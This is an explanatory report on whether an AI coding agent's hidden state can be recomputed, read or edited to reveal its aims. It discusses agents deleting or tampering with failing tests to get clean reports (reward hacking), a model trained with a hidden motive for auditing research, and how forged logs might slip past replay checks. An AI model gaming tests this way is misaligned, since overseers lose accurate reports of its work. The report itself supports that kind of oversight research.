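# Recomputing, reading and editing an AI agent's hidden state: what each reveals about its aims

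## Hidden state, logs and three properties that are easily confused

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it tools such as a command line and feeding the results back to it. People use such agents mostly to write software, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. At each step the model computes a vast number of intermediate values, almost none of which appear in the text that a user sees. The values that carry information from one step of a run to later steps make up the agent's hidden state. For most present-day models, anyone who has the weights (the fixed numbers learned in training) and a full record of the run can regenerate that state. It is much less clear how much can be learned from it about what the agent was trying to do. Part of the difficulty is that "access to the state" can mean the ability to regenerate the values, to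 understand them, or to change them to a chosen effect, and people often have one of these abilities without the others.

### How separate calls add up to a run

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent uses a model to carry out tasks. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model replies with a message and no tool request. Each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, unchanged, so the prompt at call 120 normally contains everything from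 calls 1 to 119.

Each call starts from only the prompt. OpenAI's harness keeps its requests stateless, as Bolin puts it, so the server does not have to store the conversation between calls. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as saying that when a job outlasts one session, each new session also "begins with no memory of what came before", and the agent needs some way to carry information between sessions.

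The log is the stored record of a run's prompts, generated text, tool results, settings and random seeds. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the harness writes every event to a log that only grows. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event, without needing anything stored in the old harness.

A log differs from the context window, which is the limited stretch of text the model can take in during one call. When a run outgrows the window, the harness compacts it by replacing the older material with a summary. If this happens between calls 40 and 120, an inspector who wants to regenerate the state at call 120 needs the text the model received at that call, including the summary. Regenerating the state at call 40 requires the original messages, which Anthropic notes are recoverable only if someone stored them.

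Ordinary logs often don't contain everything a replay needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, has fields for the model's name, the seed and the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of words). But recording the messages is optional, since they may contain personal data, and the standard advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A log can follow the standard and still lack this text. Logs can also contain data that their owner cannot read. In OpenAI's system, Bolin reports, the model's reasoning comes back to the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block, and the newer form of compaction also returns an encrypted item. OpenAI's servers can decrypt the reasoning, so a log may be sufficient for the company that runs the model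 but not for the customer who stores it.

### Tokens, layers and the key-value cache

Models work on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary. The larger of the two models in *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly released Swiss family, has about 70 billion weights in 80 layers. For every token, the model looks up a vector of 8,192 numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes it through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector that a layer outputs at one token position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The server draws the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

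Layers also move information between positions, through a mechanism called attention. At each position, a layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with each earlier position's key, and the better the match, the more of that earlier position's value it adds in. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so servers keep them in memory. This store, called the key-value cache, is the main form of hidden state in today's agents.

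*InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the formula in its simplest form. If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the input to layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, then

$$k_t^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell}\, h_t^{\ell}, \qquad v_t^{\ell} = W_V^{\ell}\, h_t^{\ell}.$$

Training fixes the matrices $W_K^{\ell}$ and $W_V^{\ell}$, so a layer computes each key and each value by applying a fixed matrix to its input. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the layer first rescales its input to a standard size, and that it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Both steps are deterministic.

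The number of stored values per token is two (a key and a value) times the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the width of a head. Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. In the 70-billion-weight model of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report from Meta, there are 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and a head is 128 numbers wide. That gives

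$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$$

numbers for every token, and about 16 billion for a run of 100,000 tokens. At the usual two bytes per number this takes 33 gigabytes. Ganjihal (2026), in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference*, works out about 42 gigabytes for the same model at 128,000 tokens, more than half the memory of the processor he considers. The larger Apertus model has the same dimensions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, left its architecture alone while extending its window to 262,144 tokens, which leaves room for some 43 billion numbers. Since they also published the weights, an outsider with enough hardware could regenerate all of them.

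The original Apertus vocabulary has 131,072 entries, so each token of text takes 17 bits to store, and 100,000 tokens take roughly 210 kilobytes. The cache is about 150,000 times larger, but it adds no information for someone who has the text and the weights, because together they determine every number in it.

Some models store less. By Ganjihal's figures, DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values to 1,152 bytes per token per layer, compared with 4,096 for the Llama model. Some newer designs give most of their layers a state that stays the same size as the text grows. In all these models, the state is still determined by the text and the weights.

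Servers routinely regenerate caches. They can reuse a stored cache only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, and Bolin lists everyday events that break the match, such as a change in the available tools halfway through a run. The server then has to compute the keys and values again. An inspector performs the same operation in a replay, by running the same weights on the logged inputs. The replay does not have to repeat any random draws, because the log already contains the tokens that the server drew. It reproduces the same state, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

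### Thinking without writing

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of tokens, so a complete log contains it. But a model can also do intermediate work that never becomes text. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods for this and divides them into those that extend the computation along the sequence of positions and those that deepen it by repeating layers.

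The best-known method of extending the sequence comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, who named it Coconut. Let $h_t$ be the last hidden vector at position $t$, the one from which a model normally computes its word probabilities, and let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$. An ordinary model draws a token $x_{t+1}$ and takes $e(x_{t+1})$ as its next input. Coconut skips the token:

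$$\text{next input} = h_t.$$

The vector fed back in this way is called a continuous thought. Special markers in the text show where a run of these thoughts begins and ends, and the log contains no words between them. With the dimensions of the larger Apertus model, writing a token would reduce 8,192 numbers to one choice out of 131,072, whereas a continuous thought would pass on all 8,192. A replay still regenerates these vectors, because each follows from the one before without a random draw. Hao and colleagues ran their planning experiments on GPT-2, a small, old model, but *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) has since included the method among the baselines for a new agent design.

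A looped model passes its state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, a design also called recurrent depth. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If $f$ stands for the shared layers and $s_r$ for the state after $r$ passes, then $s_{r+1} = f(s_r)$. Looping adds computation per token without adding weights or text, so each token in the log has more unseen computation behind it.

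### Recomputable, legible, editable

Hidden state is recomputable if someone can regenerate it from the log and the weights. It is legible if a person can understand it, either unaided or with a tool whose reports can be checked. It is editable if someone can change it to alter the agent's behaviour in an intended and limited way.

A house with an old heating system has an example of each property without the other two. The payment reference on the gas bill is recomputable, because the gas company's software will produce the same string again from the account number and the date. Residents can't learn anything from it, and changing a digit only makes the bank refuse the payment. The thermometer on the outside wall is legible, because anyone can tell what it means. But moving its needle doesn't change the temperature outside, and if nobody wrote down last night's low, nobody can calculate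 it now. The unlabelled valve behind the boiler is editable, because a quarter turn makes the bedroom a little warmer and leaves the other rooms as they were. Nobody understands what it does to the pipework, though, and nobody kept a record from which to work out its old setting.

An ordinary agent's key-value cache is like the payment reference in that regenerating it is routine and does nothing to explain it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that are difficult to understand. Researchers interpret them mainly with two kinds of tool. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. An activation reader, often itself a language model, turns activations into text or answers. The definition of "legible" includes the clause about checking because a language model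 can produce a fluent account of a vector even when the account is wrong.

The words "intended and limited" similarly narrow the definition of "editable". Anyone with the weights can change the agent's behaviour by overwriting part of its state with random numbers, but that is damage. A useful edit would change, say, the agent's estimate of how important a file is without affecting its command of the programming language.

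### What counts as an aim

Observers start with a fair idea of what drives an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) mentions feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations, and adds that no comparable list exists for language models, if they have drives at all. A definition of an agent's aim should therefore be based on choices rather than on anything like a felt wish. An agent's aim is what its choices are directed at, as shown by what it would do in situations the log does not contain.

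We need to look outside the log because any finite record of behaviour fits more than one aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk through small mazes towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. Those runs cannot settle whether the agent fetched the key purely as a means of reaching the goal or had some attraction to keys as such. So the researchers removed the door and left the key, now useless, in the maze. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not optimal went towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The agent seems to have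 treated the key mainly as a means, but also to have been drawn to it when it was useless, which no number of runs with the door would have shown. Whether this attraction counts as an aim is debatable. It may be no more than a habit from training texts in which a key usually turns out to matter.

Arghal and colleagues also name two ways in which behaviour can mislead. An agent that fails to reach a goal may have the aim but lack the ability, and an agent with some other aim may behave well in a test because doing so serves that aim. The second problem makes the criterion hard to apply, because "what it would do" covers situations in which the agent has no reason to suspect a test, and an inspector can only try a sample of them.

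*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that ascribing a goal to a system only reports how well some formal model fits it. One can grant much of this, since two inspectors might describe the same pattern of choices in different terms without either being wrong. But there is still a fact about whether the agent would pick up the key if the door were gone, and inspectors need facts of that kind.

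An aim in this sense can rest on text in the log, on the weights, or on state that the model computes from both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the simulated townspeople of an earlier experiment, one of whom had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party written into its initial description. If that sentence were removed, the goal would presumably disappear. An aim that rests on the weights is present in every new run, and an inspector may find no sentence in any prompt that accounts for it. For example, to test auditing methods, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led it to put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips. The third kind of aim appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet. Anthropic's activation reader indicated that the model had planned to end on "rabbit" before it got there, and neither the prompt nor the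 weights alone contained that plan. A coding agent could conceivably form a larger aim in the same way, settling on it at call 60 and carrying it in its cache to call 120 without ever writing it down.

### The deleted test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to get a test suite passing before a release. A test suite is a set of small programs that each check whether part of the software works as it should. The agent works through the failures one at a time. At call 120, it deletes a test that is still failing and writes that the test is obsolete.

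Deleting the test may have been right. Tests go out of date when the feature they check changes, and a competent engineer removes them. The agent may have judged this test out of date. Or it may have been aiming for a clean report, and deleting the test was the easiest way to get one.

Agents do tamper with tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment that let them edit the test files, and observed explicit reward hacking (scoring well on the measure of success while missing its point) by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, skips and expected outputs among the known tricks of coding agents. In one of its examples, an agent recalls an instruction about not modifying the tests, decides to create a separate test file instead, and puts it in the project's test directory.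 The paper counts this as tampering, but it could as easily be read as an agent checking its own work while trying to respect the instruction.

Software can have a clean test report and still not work properly. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with both visible and hidden tests. Every model passed the visible tests on every task, but pass rates on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap grew with task complexity.

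The two explanations of the deletion fit everything up to call 120 equally well, but they predict different behavior in cases that never came up. If the project's files had shown that the feature was still in use, an agent that had judged the test out of date should keep it and either repair the software or report the failure. An agent that wanted a clean report should still delete the test, with a different excuse, or perhaps disable it less visibly. An inspector can try this with a branch test, which restarts the run from a logged point with one thing changed and compares what follows. Here the inspector would restart the run at call 119 with the evidence about the feature altered. Because the server draws each new token at random, one restart proves little, so the inspector would want to compare how often the agent deletes the test with and without the change.

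The answer may be mixed. People under deadline pressure find it easier to believe that an inconvenient test is obsolete, and an agent whose training rewarded passing test suites might do the same. The agent would then really believe the test was obsolete, but that belief would depend on how much trouble the test was causing. We could check for this by running a second branch with the same evidence about the feature, but with no deadline or with a failure that is easy to fix.

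## The view that a complete log leaves nothing hidden

One response to the deleted test is that the agent had nowhere to keep a secret. On this view, the key-value cache is only a saved calculation. Anyone with the log and the weights can repeat it, so the agent cannot have carried a private memory from call 1 to call 120.

People often make this case in online forums when arguing about whether language models have a working memory. In one argument, a sceptic worried about the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that expands a token's vector into a much wider one, processes it and shrinks it back down. Later tokens can use the narrow result but not the wide values. If the network worked out a cure for cancer in the wide values and passed on only a fragment, the rest would seem to be lost. An opponent replied that the wide values are deterministic functions of the network's inputs,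 which are still there, so no information is lost and the model can repeat the work. The sceptic more or less accepted this and complained instead about wasted effort.

Others compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on his notes. If he doesn't write something down, he loses it. By the same reasoning, an inspector who has all of an agent's notes has all the information the agent had.

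### The argument in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, gives this argument an exact form. The entropy of an unknown quantity $X$ measures how uncertain someone is about it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after someone learns $Y$.

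Let $L$ be the log, $W$ the weights, $S$ the hidden state and $A$ the agent's aim. If replay works, there is a function $f$ such that $S = f(L, W)$. For any given log and weights, $S$ then has only one possible value, so

$$H(S \mid L, W) = 0.$$

The information that $S$ gives about $A$, to someone who already has $L$ and $W$, is

$$I(A; S \mid L, W) = H(S \mid L, W) - H(S \mid A, L, W).$$

The first term on the right is zero. The second cannot be negative or exceed the first, because also learning the aim cannot increase average uncertainty about the state. So the second term is also zero, and the state adds no Shannon information about the aim.

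A toy agent illustrates the role of the conditions. Its log $L$ is a whole number from 1 to 4, and its only weight $W$ is 2 or 3, with all combinations equally likely. Its hidden state is the remainder after dividing $L \times W$ by 5. If the state is 3 or 4, the agent aims for a clean report. If it is 1 or 2, the agent is acting on an honest judgement.

| Log | State if the weight is 2 | State if the weight is 3 |
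|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

An inspector who knows nothing has 2 bits of uncertainty about the state and 1 bit about the aim. An inspector who knows that the log is 3 and the weight is 3 can work out that the state is 4 and the agent's aim is a clean report, so a printout of the state would add nothing. But an inspector who has only the log is left with two possible states, 1 and 4, which go with different aims, and the printout would add one bit of information. A complete log therefore leaves nothing hidden only if the inspector also has the weights. A customer who rents a closed model doesn't have them, even if the customer keeps a perfect log.

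In the toy agent, the log and the weight determine the aim as well as the state. The same should be true of a real agent, if its aim is a matter of what it would do in other situations, because the weights and the log fix the probability of every action it could take in every continuation of the run. So $H(A \mid L, W)$ is also zero, and someone with unlimited computing power would know for certain why the agent deleted the test. I think this is the best version of the view. Its weakness is that Shannon's measure treats everything that follows from the data as known, however much work it takes to derive, so it is a poor guide to the information an actual inspector can use.

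### Throwing the cache away

The premise that $S$ is a function of $L$ and $W$ has some direct experimental support. Qasim and colleagues call the cache entirely redundant. During an ordinary run, they saved the cached keys and values, along with the vector that entered each layer at each token position. They then recomputed the keys and values from those vectors and compared the two sets number by number. Across six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights, the largest difference was exactly zero in every layer that attends to the whole text. It stayed at zero when they changed the number format.

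"Bit-identical" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The researchers multiplied the same vectors by the same matrices in the same order, on the same Apple computer, and got the same bits. They also started from vectors saved during the run, whereas an inspector starts from a log. But the text determines the embeddings that enter the first layer, and each layer's output depends only on its input at that position and earlier ones. So the text determines the first layer's output, which determines the second's, and so on through the remaining layers.

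Another of their tests was closer to a replay. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache, then wrote them again without it, reprocessing the whole text at every step and always choosing the most probable token. All six produced the same 30 tokens both times, though they took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. But 30 tokens is not many, and *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that in standard 16-bit arithmetic, runs with and without a cache diverge and can produce different text.

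Qasim and colleagues also moved state from one run into another. They used a question about the capital of Australia in one run and a question about the language people speak in France in the other. When they replaced the vectors at one layer of the French run with those from the Australian run, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run. This happened at every layer of the two models for which they give layer counts. If the French question had left a trace anywhere else in the model, the probabilities should have differed.

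The recomputation failed only in Gemma 3's sliding-window layers, which make up 29 of its 34 layers and attend only to a window of recent tokens. These layers count positions from the start of the window, but the formula counted from the start of the text, so the recomputed keys were wrong. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is close to guessing. A defender of the view can fairly answer that the start of the window also follows from the log, so the error was in the formula and isn't a sign of extra memory. But $W$ must still include the exact program that runs the model, not just the weights.

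### From the state back to the prompt

A replay computes the hidden state from the text. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse direction, from state to text. They proved that a standard language model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token position. That one vector therefore identifies the whole prompt.

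The theorem applies to models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Every component of the model must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes the function around every point. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error), with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights.

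The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof rules out zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same final vector. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

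One can build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In a model the size of the larger Apertus, the last vector has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total. A token takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,711 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector. The last vector alone therefore cannot be a complete record of the text of a long agent run.

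SipIt, the researchers' algorithm for recovering prompts, avoids this problem because it uses the vectors at every token position in a chosen layer. Each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so SipIt can work from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each letter and finds that only "a" matches the first observed vector. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the second vector and finds that "a b" matches. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, this takes at most $T \times |V|$ trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

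In tests on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every ten-token prompt tested on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, after the researchers had rounded those weights to 4 bits. The researchers also looked for collisions, where two prompts produce the same final vector. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair within their threshold of one millionth. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, compared over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collision. A blog commentary that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, treats these searches as a sanity check, since nobody can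 search all prompts and the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

If the state determines the text and the text determines the state, they are two encodings of the same information. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the information is still in the state. They also argue that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' words, and should treat the states accordingly.

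None of this helps much in understanding what the state means. SipIt finds a prompt by guessing and comparing, without interpreting any of the numbers in a vector. Given the coding agent's state, it would return the text of the log, which the inspector has already read, including the remark that the test is obsolete. The theorem also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing and has no aims to discover. The vectors preserve trivial differences along with important ones. The closest pairs the researchers examined were mostly pieces of code that differed only in a few blank lines at the end.

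### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

Continuous thoughts look like a problem for the view, because the log contains no words for them, but the argument covers them too. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues usually fixed the number of thoughts in advance. If $h_0$ is the state that the model computes from the prompt, and $f$ is one step of the model with its weights held fixed, then

$$h_1 = f(h_0), \quad h_2 = f(f(h_0)), \quad h_3 = f(f(f(h_0))),$$

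and so on. With no random draws along the way, the prompt and the weights determine every thought.

Jung (2026) ran into this obstacle in practice in *Dropout-GRPO*. GRPO trains a model by having it attempt the same question several times and learn from the attempts that score above the group's average. A Coconut model has exactly the same thoughts on every attempt, so unless there is a good deal of randomness in how it writes the answer, all the attempts get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

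Oddly, this means wordless reasoning can need less record-keeping than written reasoning. An inspector who wants to replay a written chain of thought needs either every token the server sampled or the random seed used to sample them. For a Coconut model, the prompt, the weights and the number of steps are enough to regenerate the thoughts. The same should be true of the method in *LaTER* (2026), which gets an existing reasoning model to take several continuous steps without extra training. A fixed calculation turns each final vector into the next input, the steps stay in the cache, and the model then writes the rest of its reasoning in words.

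The argument fails if someone adds noise and does not record it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds noise deliberately, so that a model can try several lines of thought and keep the best. One method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network, and the other adds small random numbers to each thought. The state then depends on the noise as well as on the prompt and the weights, so $H(S \mid L, W)$ is greater than zero unless the log includes the random seed. Jung also used dropout to get GRPO working, and saved the seed. Restoring it gives a bit-identical copy of the original thoughts, as long as the weights have not changed.

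### What an inspector gains from replay

If a replay from the log and the weights reproduces the run, the agent needed nothing else to produce it, which gives an inspector good reason to rule out a separate store. This also holds when the agent leaves notes for itself. If it wrote a file at call 30 and read it at call 110, the log contains the file's contents twice, first in a command and later in a tool result. An inspector might not understand what the note was for, but could still read it.

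Replay can also expose a record that someone has altered. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method for checking whether a company really ran the model it claims to have run, with the settings it claims to have used. For each candidate token $i$, the server adds random noise to the model's score:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number generated from the seed. The server outputs the token with the highest $z_i$. A checker with the same weights and seed can calculate the same values and predict the token. In the researchers' tests, over 98% of the predictions matched, and small numerical differences explain the rest. When a prediction misses, the checker measures how far the logged token's $z_i$ fell below the predicted token's, and averages these gaps over many tokens. With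 300 tokens, the checker could tell almost perfectly whether the company had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits.

The inspector needs the seed because a forger could write a false transcript, run the model over it and save the resulting activations. Replaying the transcript would then produce matching activations, because the saved ones are correct for that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a match proves the activations can be reconstructed from the text, not that the model generated it. With the seed, the inspector can also check whether the model would have chosen those words. I don't expect this to catch every edit, because the method relies on averages. A forger might escape detection by replacing one word with another to which the model gave almost the same probability.

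A third benefit is that inspectors can examine an old run with tools developed after it took place. To replay a run, the inspector gives the model the whole log as a single input and gets the activations at every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note that this typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text did. Nobody has to store the tens of gigabytes of hidden state in the meantime, as long as someone keeps the log, the weights and a working copy of the program. If the developer deletes a retired model, people can still read its old logs as text but can't replay them.

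Regenerating hidden state later may be especially useful for continuous thoughts, which *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes as having no inherent textual interpretation. The paper is about detecting misaligned reasoning in them. If such a detector became reliable in a few years, an inspector could regenerate the thoughts from a run made today and apply the detector to them.

### The same deletion again

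Suppose the company replays the coding agent's run up to call 120, with the original weights and seed. The agent deletes the same test and again writes that the test is obsolete. The inspector can now be fairly confident that nobody has rewritten the log and that the agent did not depend on instructions missing from it. This would be a useful result if the company had suspected tampering.

But it tells the inspector nothing new about why the agent deleted the test. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the agent wanted a clean report, $J$ the hypothesis that it judged the test out of date, and $R$ the observation that the replay matches the log. By Bayes' rule,

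$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(J \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid J)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(J)}.$$

A replay of a genuine log should match the log whichever hypothesis is true, so the first fraction on the right is 1. An inspector who thought before the replay that an honest judgement was three times as likely as a wish for a clean report should still think so afterwards.

If the agent formed an unwritten plan at call 60, replay would regenerate it along with the other numbers in the cache. To change the odds, the inspector needs evidence that would differ between the two hypotheses, such as a trustworthy reading of those numbers or the result of a branch test.

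## The view that regenerated state is still opaque

Critics of the entropy argument reply that it leads to a false conclusion. If inspectors count as knowing whatever follows from their data, then an inspector with the log and the weights already knew, before replaying anything, why the agent deleted the test, yet nobody at the company could have explained the deletion then.

The same reasoning gives odd results in arithmetic. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes and determines the smaller one, so the conditional entropy of that prime given 8,633 is zero. Most people would still need a few minutes to find that it is 89. If the two primes have several hundred digits each, the entropy is still zero, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on this difficulty.

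On this view, a replay only exchanges one set of uninterpretable numbers for another. The inspector combines 70 billion weights with the log and gets 16 billion keys and values. To state this view precisely, we need a measure of information that depends on who is reading.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with an army that has intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's terms, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an army without that power learns nothing from them.

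Their measure therefore starts from the set of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use, which they call a predictive family, $\mathcal{V}$. Each method $f$ in the family takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every possible answer $y$. Without an observation, it gives the probability $f[\varnothing](y)$. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is

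$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is a penalty for having given the true answer a low probability. It is 0 bits for a reader who was certain of the truth, 1 bit for one who gave it 50%, and 2 bits for one who gave it 25%. The formula takes the lowest average penalty that any method in the family can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which the observation lowers it:

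$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must let the reader ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

Suppose a commander has to radio one of two equally likely orders, wait or attack. He flips a coin and sends the result as a digit, 0 or 1. He then sends the same digit again for "wait" or the other digit for "attack".

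| Order | Coin gives 0 | Coin gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 00 | 11 |
| Attack | 01 | 10 |

An enemy clerk picks up both digits. Together they determine the order, so the message carries the full 1 bit of Shannon information. But suppose the clerk can base a prediction on only one digit at a time. The first digit is a 1 in half of the "wait" messages and half of the "attack" messages, and so is the second. If the clerk gives "attack" a probability of 60% whenever the first digit is 1, the average penalty on those messages is

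$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log_2 0.6 - \log_2 0.4) \approx 1.03 \text{ bits},$$

which is slightly worse than the 1 bit that comes from always answering 50%. The clerk's best average penalty is 1 bit with the message and 1 bit without it, so the usable information is zero.

Now a colleague compares the digits and gives the clerk a new one, 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The new digit contains only information that was already in the message, but the clerk can read the order from it, so the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

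Shannon information can't rise in this way. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y),$$

a result known as the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has $X$ could compute $t(X)$ without help, and so has nothing to learn from it. With a limited reader, that step fails. The clerk could not compare the digits, so he gained something when a colleague did it for him. If he had been able to compare them himself, the colleague would have saved him some effort and the usable information would have been 1 bit from the start.

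Xu and colleagues make the same point about RSA, where the reader's limits are realistic. The encrypted text and the public key determine the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about things such as the message's topic. But for people and ordinary language software, the encrypted version carries almost no usable information about the topic, and decryption increases it.

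### Whether replay is more like decryption or encryption

A replay is also a kind of processing, and the definition leaves open whether it increases usable information. Anyone who thinks regenerated state is still opaque therefore has to show that a replay doesn't increase it.

Regenerated state is opaque to people reading without tools. They can read the log, including the agent's remark that the test is obsolete, but a replay turns each token of that remark into 163,840 numbers, which are harder for them to understand than the text.

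The answer is less clear for an inspector with a probe. The model's state already holds the results of its work on the text, but a small classifier may or may not be able to pick them out. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the internal representations of neural networks and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding of a property can have high Shannon information but low usable information. The commander's cipher is a small example. A linear probe gives each digit a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. On his four messages, it can do no better than an average penalty of 1 bit, the same as the clerk's. If an agent's state encoded its aim in a similar way, a linear probe would find nothing, and the inspector could not tell whether the state encoded an aim at all.

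An inspector normally has the log already, so the useful quantity is what the state adds to it. For an aim $A$, a log $L$ and a state $S$, this is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid L, S).$$

The amount of usable information could be zero for one inspector and large for another with better tools. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated reliably from a sample if the family of methods is not too complex. However, each item in the sample has to pair an observation with the correct answer, so an estimate for aims requires runs in which someone already knows why the agent acted as it did. Researchers can produce such runs by deliberately training a motive into a model, as Anthropic did with its chocolate-loving version of Claude, but they have no comparable set of runs for motives that nobody intended.

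Even a method that helps on average can mislead in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which can be negative. Suppose our inspector starts with a 75% probability that the agent honestly judged the test obsolete. She then sees a pattern in the state that reminds her of deception in some other model, and lowers this to 40%. If the agent was in fact honest, the state has given her

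$$\log_2 \frac{0.40}{0.75} \approx -0.91 \text{ bits}$$

of information, and she would have done better to leave it alone.

### A mountain of computer tape

Philosophers of science encountered this problem when scientists began to rely on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowing or justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Both kinds of opacity are relative to a knower, as usable information is. Humphreys also thinks that philosophers of computational science have to ask what is possible in practice instead of what is possible in principle. The complaint about the entropy argument is more or less the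 same.

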